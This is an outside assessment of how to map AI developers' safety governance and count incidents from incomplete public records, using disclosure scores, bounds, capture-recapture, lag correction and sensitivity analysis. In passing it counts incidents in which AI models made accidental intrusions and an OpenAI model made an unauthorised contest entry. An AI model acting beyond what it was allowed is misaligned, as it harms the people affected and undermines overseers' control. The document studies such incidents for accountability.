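| Source type | Outside assessment, based on public documents and a company survey |
| Date | Evidence up to 3 June 2026, published in July 2026 |
| Still to check | Google DeepMind's safety framework and model cards, its survey answers, Alphabet's filings and board committee charters, court records, press reports |

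The code is "not searched" because the institute's remark is a line in a list of recommendations, with no record of a search for this fact. "Unclear" could also mean that the documents never mention such a body, mention one vaguely, or conflict, and those would get different codes.

After going through the list, the mapper could still reach different answers. A document that gives a safety council the final decision would justify "shown present", provided the council isn't made up of executives. A statement that the chief executive always decides would justify "shown absent". A statement that a council advises the chief executive would show only that the council advises, so the mapper would have to check for other bodies.

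If a full search found nothing, the silence would be fairly good evidence that the developer has no such body. Naming one would reveal nothing useful to a thief, and it would earn the developer credit in an index with a public request for this information. If 60% of developers with such a body would have named it, an estimated probability of 0.5 that the body exists would fall to about 0.29. The institute's remark alone justifies a smaller drop. If its staff had only an even chance of noticing a statement about the body, the estimate should fall to about 0.41. The 60% and the even chance are guesses, and another mapper could reasonably choose different ones.

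### Does this reward secrecy?

If a map gives each developer only one score and leaves blanks out of it, a company could exploit these rules by publishing its three best controls and keeping quiet about the rest. Here are two invented developers that a mapper has checked for the same ten controls, none of which the law requires them to disclose.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
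| Shown present | 6 | 3 |
| Shown absent | 2 | 0 |
| No public evidence | 2 | 7 |
| Governance score, leaving out blanks | 75% | 100% |
| Governance score, counting blanks as zero | 60% | 30% |
| Disclosure score | 80% | 30% |

Leaving blanks out of the score gives B a perfect governance score based on only three of the ten questions, which is absurd. Counting blanks as zero puts A ahead, but it treats B's seven blanks as missing controls without evidence that those controls are missing. The mapper should publish both versions next to a separate disclosure score, which is the share of the ten questions that the evidence settles. When the two governance scores rank the companies differently, as they do here, the evidence doesn't establish which company is better governed, and the mapper should state this in words on the map.

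The separate disclosure score also puts pressure on B to disclose more, without assuming anything about what it hasn't disclosed. Suppose B admits that it lacks one of the seven controls. Its disclosure score rises from 30% to 40%. Its governance score stays at 30% if blanks count as zero, but drops from 100% to 75% if blanks are left out. A map that published only the governance score with blanks left out would therefore penalize B for the admission.

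A mapper with a defensible disclosure rate could also give each blank partial credit. With a starting estimate of 0.5 and the 80% rate, each blank counts as 0.17 of a control, so A scores 63% and B scores 42%. At the 20% rate, A scores 69% and B scores 61%. But if B belongs to a more secretive industry culture than A, so that the 80% rate suits A and the 20% rate suits B, A's lead shrinks to two points, 63% to 61%.

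Journalists will want a single number, but any single number will lose these distinctions. If mappers have to choose one, the disclosure score is the safest, as long as they label it as a measure of only what the public can find out.

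## How to estimate what the public record misses

A disclosure score gives the share of questions that the evidence settles, but readers will also want an estimate for the rest. Economists, epidemiologists and human-rights researchers have methods for estimating what a record leaves out, all of which depend on assumptions about why things are missing. No published study appears to apply these methods to AI developers' governance decisions, so the examples here use either invented figures or counts from the 2026 incidents, along with the closest published work on AI incidents.

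### Worst-case bounds

Five of nine developers answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. Suppose, as a made-up example, that three of them reported that their safety team can delay a launch. If none of the four developers that didn't answer gives its safety team this power, the share that does is 3/9. If all four do, it is 7/9. The true share must be between 33% and 78%.

The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the general rule:

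known yes answers / all developers ≤ true share ≤ (known yes answers + missing answers) / all developers

The width of the range always equals the share of missing answers, here 4/9, so a larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow it. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that identification problems like this one improve only with better data, such as a survey with fewer missing answers.

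The rule also works on a real question from the institute's survey, which asked whether outside safety tests came before broad internal use. Meta said yes, OpenAI said no, and Z.ai had commissioned no outside tests. The answer is unknown for the other six of the nine developers, so based on these answers, the share that tested first is between 1/9 and 7/9.

Many researchers find such ranges too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 he thought its results were too large to use. Manski replies that a wide range accurately reflects what the data can support. An analyst can narrow the range by adding assumptions, but stronger assumptions make the result less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

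| Assumption about the four silent developers | Share with the power | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3/9 to 7/9 | Some answers are false |
| They have it no more often than the five that answered | 3/9 to 5/9 | Well-run companies ignore surveys |
| They have it exactly as often | 60% | Having the power affects whether a company answers |

In the second row, 60% of four developers is 2.4, so at most two of them can have the power. I think this assumption is defensible because a company has little reason to hide a control that would earn it credit. But a Chinese developer with a strong internal veto might see no benefit in answering an American nonprofit, and a few such companies would make the upper limit too low.

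The 60% in the last row comes from assuming that answers are missing at random. Manski argues that this assumption is rarely credible unless the researcher ran a well-controlled experiment. A company whose safety team has no power has an obvious reason not to return the form.

Even the widest range holds only if the five answers are truthful. If one of them might be wrong in either direction, the range becomes 2/9 to 8/9.

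A mapper can also calculate bounds for a single developer. In the previous section's invented example, developer A had six of ten controls, lacked two and left two blank, so its true score is between 60% and 80%. Developer B had three and left seven blank, so its score is between 30% and 100%. B's range contains all of A's, so a mapper can't rank them on this evidence.

### Overlap between two lists

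Bounds work when the mapper knows how many answers are missing, but nobody knows the total number of incidents. Ecologists have the same problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked. Hendrix and Salehyan (2015), in *No News Is Good News*, proposed using this method, called capture-recapture, for events drawn from several sources.

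Suppose two researchers separately compile lists of incidents at AI developers. The first list has 20, the second has 15, and 10 incidents are on both. The second list therefore contains half of the first list's incidents. If it also contains half of all incidents, the total must be 30. The general formula is

total = (length of list 1 × length of list 2) / number on both = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The lists contain 25 different incidents between them (20 + 15 − 10), so the estimate is that both researchers missed five.

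*Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) describes two standard assumptions behind this estimate. An incident's presence on one list must not change its chance of being on the other, and every incident must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. Researchers also have to match entries across the lists correctly. If they miss two of the 10 matches, the estimate rises to 37.5.

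Lists of AI incidents probably violate both assumptions, because they rely on the same news stories. Suppose 60 incidents occurred and the press covered 30. The first researcher finds two-thirds of the covered incidents and the second finds half, independently of each other. Their lists have 20 and 15 incidents, with 10 on both, as before. The formula gives 30, the number of incidents in the news. The other 30 could not appear on either list, so comparing press-based lists cannot reveal them. Almost all routine decisions inside a developer are missed for the same reason.

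A less extreme version occurs when serious incidents are more likely than minor ones to get onto both lists. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) gives severe cases of a disease as an example. Statisticians can express the link between two lists as an odds ratio: the odds of being on list 2 for incidents that are on list 1, divided by the same odds for incidents that aren't. The number that both lists miss is then

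missed by both = odds ratio × (only on list 1 × only on list 2) / number on both

In the example, 10 incidents are only on the first list and 5 are only on the second.

| Odds ratio | Missed by both | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (independent lists) | 5 | 30 |
| 2 | 10 | 35 |
| 4 | 20 | 45 |
| 10 | 50 | 75 |

The data fit every row equally well. Lum and Ball point out that two lists provide only three counts, too few to estimate the four unknowns in the model with dependence. With three or more lists, researchers can estimate the dependence between pairs of lists, but they still need some assumption about the incidents that every list misses.

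A count of killings by American police shows how much this can matter. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics used two official lists, assumed that they were independent, and estimated 7,427 killings over eight years, including 2,103 that were on neither list. But for one of the lists, 26 of the 50 states had identified killings solely from the media, and killings that made the news were probably more likely to be on the other list too. Ball and Lum, in *How many police homicides in the US?*, applied odds ratios from countries where they had more than two lists. With the ratios from Colombia, which they considered the closest match, the median estimate was 10,091 killings, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 7,931 to 13,965. The median implies that about 4,800 killings were on neither list, more than double the Bureau's estimate.

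For AI, the obvious two lists to compare are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. Mengesha and colleagues think the two probably share many sources, so the formula would give too low a total. Matching their entries would also be laborious. For 2025, the monitor had 77 entries about chatbots and self-harm in the United States, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and articles about general patterns. A newer collection has a similar weakness. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) reports that the registry's largest source is a single research site and that none of its counts estimates how common incidents are.

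A mapper might instead compare developers' own disclosures with a list of faults that outsiders found. These sources are more independent of the press, but comparing them can make the estimated total too high rather than too low. Once a developer has published a fault, a reporter can no longer reveal it, so few faults will be on both lists, and a small overlap raises the estimate. The second list should therefore include every fault that outsiders detected, whoever published it first.

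### Correcting for reporting lag

The most recent months on a map nearly always show too few incidents, because many aren't public yet. The 2026 incidents with at least approximate dates show how long they can take to become public.

| Incident | When it happened | First public disclosure | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July | 16 July | At most 15 days |
| OpenAI model's unauthorised contest entry | By about 11 May | 20 July | At least 10 weeks |
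| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 30 July | Up to 17 weeks |
| Google's three incidents | May | 18 September | 16 to 20 weeks |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | After 1 August | At least 6 months |

On 30 June, the public knew of none of these incidents, so the first half of the year appeared free of them. By 18 September, at least six incidents from those months were public. A chart of incidents by month made that day would have shown an improvement in the latest months that might not have been real. Epidemiologists faced the same problem during the pandemic. *Nowcasting Covid-19 statistics reported with delay* (2020) describes how late reports from Swedish hospitals created "an illusion of a downward trend" in the latest figures.

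*Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) uses a simple correction:

corrected count = incidents disclosed so far / share normally disclosed by that age

Suppose a map shows six incidents from a quarter that ended a year ago and two from the latest quarter. If 75% of incidents normally become public within a year and 25% within a few weeks of the quarter's end, the corrected counts are 6 / 0.75 = 8 and 2 / 0.25 = 8. The apparent improvement was entirely due to the lag. (These figures are invented.)

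This works only for incidents that eventually become public. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025), for example, sets a maximum delay by which every event has been reported. That is reasonable for hospital deaths, but some of a developer's faults may never become public, so the divisor must also account for the share that do. If that share is 40%, each quarter in the example had 20 incidents, not 8. The dates of disclosed incidents contain no information about the ones that stay hidden, so the share has to be estimated from another source.

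The correction also doesn't help when a lab has no disclosed incidents, as was true of Google on 1 August, because zero divided by any share is still zero. A mapper can, however, work out how many incidents could have occurred without any becoming public. If each incident has a 25% chance of being public by now, there is about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) that none of ten incidents would be public.

A simple average of recent lags between incident and disclosure will be too short, because an incident from last month can be on the record only if somebody disclosed it quickly. The mapper should estimate the normal lag from older incidents, or use a model that allows for incidents not yet disclosed.

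Reporting lags also change over time. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) found that data breach reports were taking longer to arrive in most of the US states it examined. For one group of California breaches, 65% of reports arrived within two calendar quarters at the start of 2012, but by the end of 2021 reaching that share took three. An analyst who kept using the 2012 figures would have undercounted recent breaches.

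A single event can change the reporting lag for all AI developers, as the Hugging Face attack did. Severity may also affect the lag. OpenAI has said that it discloses its most severe incidents first, so its minor incidents need a larger correction than its serious ones. For data breaches, however, *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found no apparent relationship between size and reporting delay, and Uber's breach of 57 million people's records took 13 months to become public. About a dozen cases across four companies are too few to estimate these differences well.

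### How wrong the assumptions must be to reverse a ranking

When a mapper can't measure how likely incidents are to become public, they can try a range of values and see which conclusions survive. This is sensitivity analysis. For a ranking of two developers by their number of incidents, the calculation is

estimated incidents = known incidents / (detection rate × disclosure rate)

The detection rate is the share of incidents that anyone notices, and the disclosure rate is the share of noticed incidents that become public. By 18 September, the public knew of four accidental intrusions by Anthropic's models and three by Google's. If Anthropic's rates are both 90%, dividing its four known incidents by both rates gives an estimate of 4.9. The table shows the estimate for Google under different rates.

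| Google's detection rate | 90% disclosed | 70% disclosed | 50% disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 3.7 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| 70% | 4.8 | 6.1 | 8.6 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 8.6 | 12.0 |

Google has more incidents than Anthropic in six of the nine cells. The ranking reverses once the product of Google's two rates falls below three-quarters of the product of Anthropic's. A gap of that size is easy to believe, given Anthropic's search of its own transcripts and Google's weeks of silence, so the order of the two companies means very little. If one developer had 30 known incidents and another had 2, the rates would have to differ by a factor of 15 to reverse the order, and a mapper could report the ranking with more confidence. In either case, the most useful figure to publish is this factor, because readers can judge whether it is plausible.

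The table treats the rates as fixed for each company, but they can differ between kinds of incident at the same company. It also compares totals, so to compare how often things go wrong, the mapper would need to vary the number of test runs as well.

Trout and colleagues ran a different sensitivity test on their ratio of AI incidents to usage, which fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025. They recalculated the trend 45 times, leaving out one or two data sources each time, and the ratio fell in 44 of the recalculations. In the exception, the only incident data left were the developers' own disclosures.

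That test shows that the fall doesn't depend on any one source, but it can't detect a bias that the sources share. A tipping-point calculation shows how large that bias would have to be to explain the whole fall. By 2025 the ratio was 19.6% of its 2023 level, so an incident's chance of getting into the data would have to have dropped to about a fifth of what it was in 2023. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting to the AI Incident Database has grown, but they don't estimate by how much.

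Mengesha and colleagues report how likely each conclusion is under their assumptions. They estimate that conversations in which chatbots mishandled self-harm rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while all conversations on the subject tripled. Allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the mishandled counts and 1.5 in the totals, they give a 59% probability that chatbots became safer per conversation, 10% that they became more harmful, and 32% that the data can't settle it. These percentages depend on the error factors, which are rough guesses. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100. This probably applies to many questions about internal deployment.

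### Why selection models don't work here

Economists often want more than a range of scenarios, and in the 1970s James Heckman developed a model that estimates the bias itself. His best-known application was to wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. The model has one equation for who works and another for what they earn, and it allows the unexplained parts of the two equations to be correlated.

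For governance, the equations would cover whether a developer discloses its practices and how good those practices are. In the simplest version, with bell-shaped distributions, the result is

average among disclosers = true average + *ρ* × *σ* × *λ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of governance quality across developers, and *ρ* is the correlation between willingness to disclose and governance quality. *λ* depends only on the share of developers that disclose, and is about 0.71 when five of nine do. If *σ* is 20 points, the developers that disclose score about 7 points above the true average when *ρ* is 0.5 and about 7 points below it when *ρ* is −0.5.

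To estimate *ρ* credibly, the analyst needs an instrument, which is something that changes whether a developer discloses without affecting how well it is governed. In wage studies, researchers have used the number of young children a woman has, on the argument that it affects whether she works but not what an employer would pay her. (Critics dispute even that.)

AI developers offer no good instrument, meaning something that changes how much a company discloses but is otherwise unrelated to how well it is governed. A planned share sale forces a company to disclose more, but it also gives the company reasons to reorganise its board. California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to follow them. Lawsuits bring out documents, but they often arise from disputes over how the company was run. Without an instrument, the estimate of *ρ* rests on the assumption that quality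 follows a bell curve, which nobody can check when four of the nine scores are missing.

The sample is also far too small. Even a basic version with one instrument has five unknowns (the average, *σ*, *ρ* and two for the disclosure equation), which the analyst would have to estimate from nine yes-or-no decisions and five scores. Changing one company's score could change the sign of *ρ*.

Manski uses instruments more cautiously, to narrow bounds. In his example, the data put the survival rates of three doctors' patients between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%, respectively. If all three groups have the same true rate, it must be between 50% and 60%, where the ranges overlap. A mapper could do the same with developers in different countries, but would have to assume that governance is equally good in each. If the ranges didn't overlap, the mapper would know that the assumption was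 false.

### Checking a frozen map

Mappers can also test their map against evidence that comes out later. They save a dated copy that nobody may edit, then wait for court exhibits, audits and official investigations. For each entry the new evidence covers, they record whether it confirms the entry, overturns it or fills in a blank. They have to judge the entry by the facts on the date of the copy, because a company may have added or dropped a control since then.

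A map made on 1 August 2026 would have shown four intrusions across Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Within seven weeks, the public learned of seven more, and at least four of those (Google's three and Anthropic's from January) had already happened by 1 August. The map would therefore have included at most half of the intrusions that had occurred by then. This is a reason to be cautious about the next map, though the test is small and covers only one kind of event in one unusual summer.

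In an invented example of the test, a frozen map of controls has 50 entries coded "shown present" and 40 coded "no public evidence". Two years later, court exhibits and audits provide evidence on 20 of the 90 entries.

| Code on the frozen map | Entries | Later evidence covers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shown present | 50 | 12 | 10 confirmed, 2 overturned |
| No public evidence | 40 | 8 | 5 had the control, 3 didn't |

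The results for the blanks are especially valuable. If the mapper had estimated a 30% chance that a silent developer has a given control, finding it in five of eight cases would suggest that the estimate was too low.

But the new evidence is a biased sample too. Lawyers request documents about matters in dispute, so court exhibits are more likely to cover controls that failed. Auditors under Illinois's law will check what developers have published, so they may never look at the blanks. Of these 12 "shown present" entries, 2 were wrong, but we can't assume the same error rate for the other 38. Without assumptions about those 38, the share of wrong entries among all 50 could be anywhere from 4% (2/50) to 80% (40/50).

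A random sample would remove most of this problem. If the mapper chose 12 of the 50 entries at random, and an auditor with access to internal records checked them all and found 2 errors, a fair estimate of the error rate would be about 17%, with a margin of error from roughly 2% to 48%. Developers would have to agree to the check before knowing which entries were in the sample, and the mapper would have to count any refusals as missing answers.
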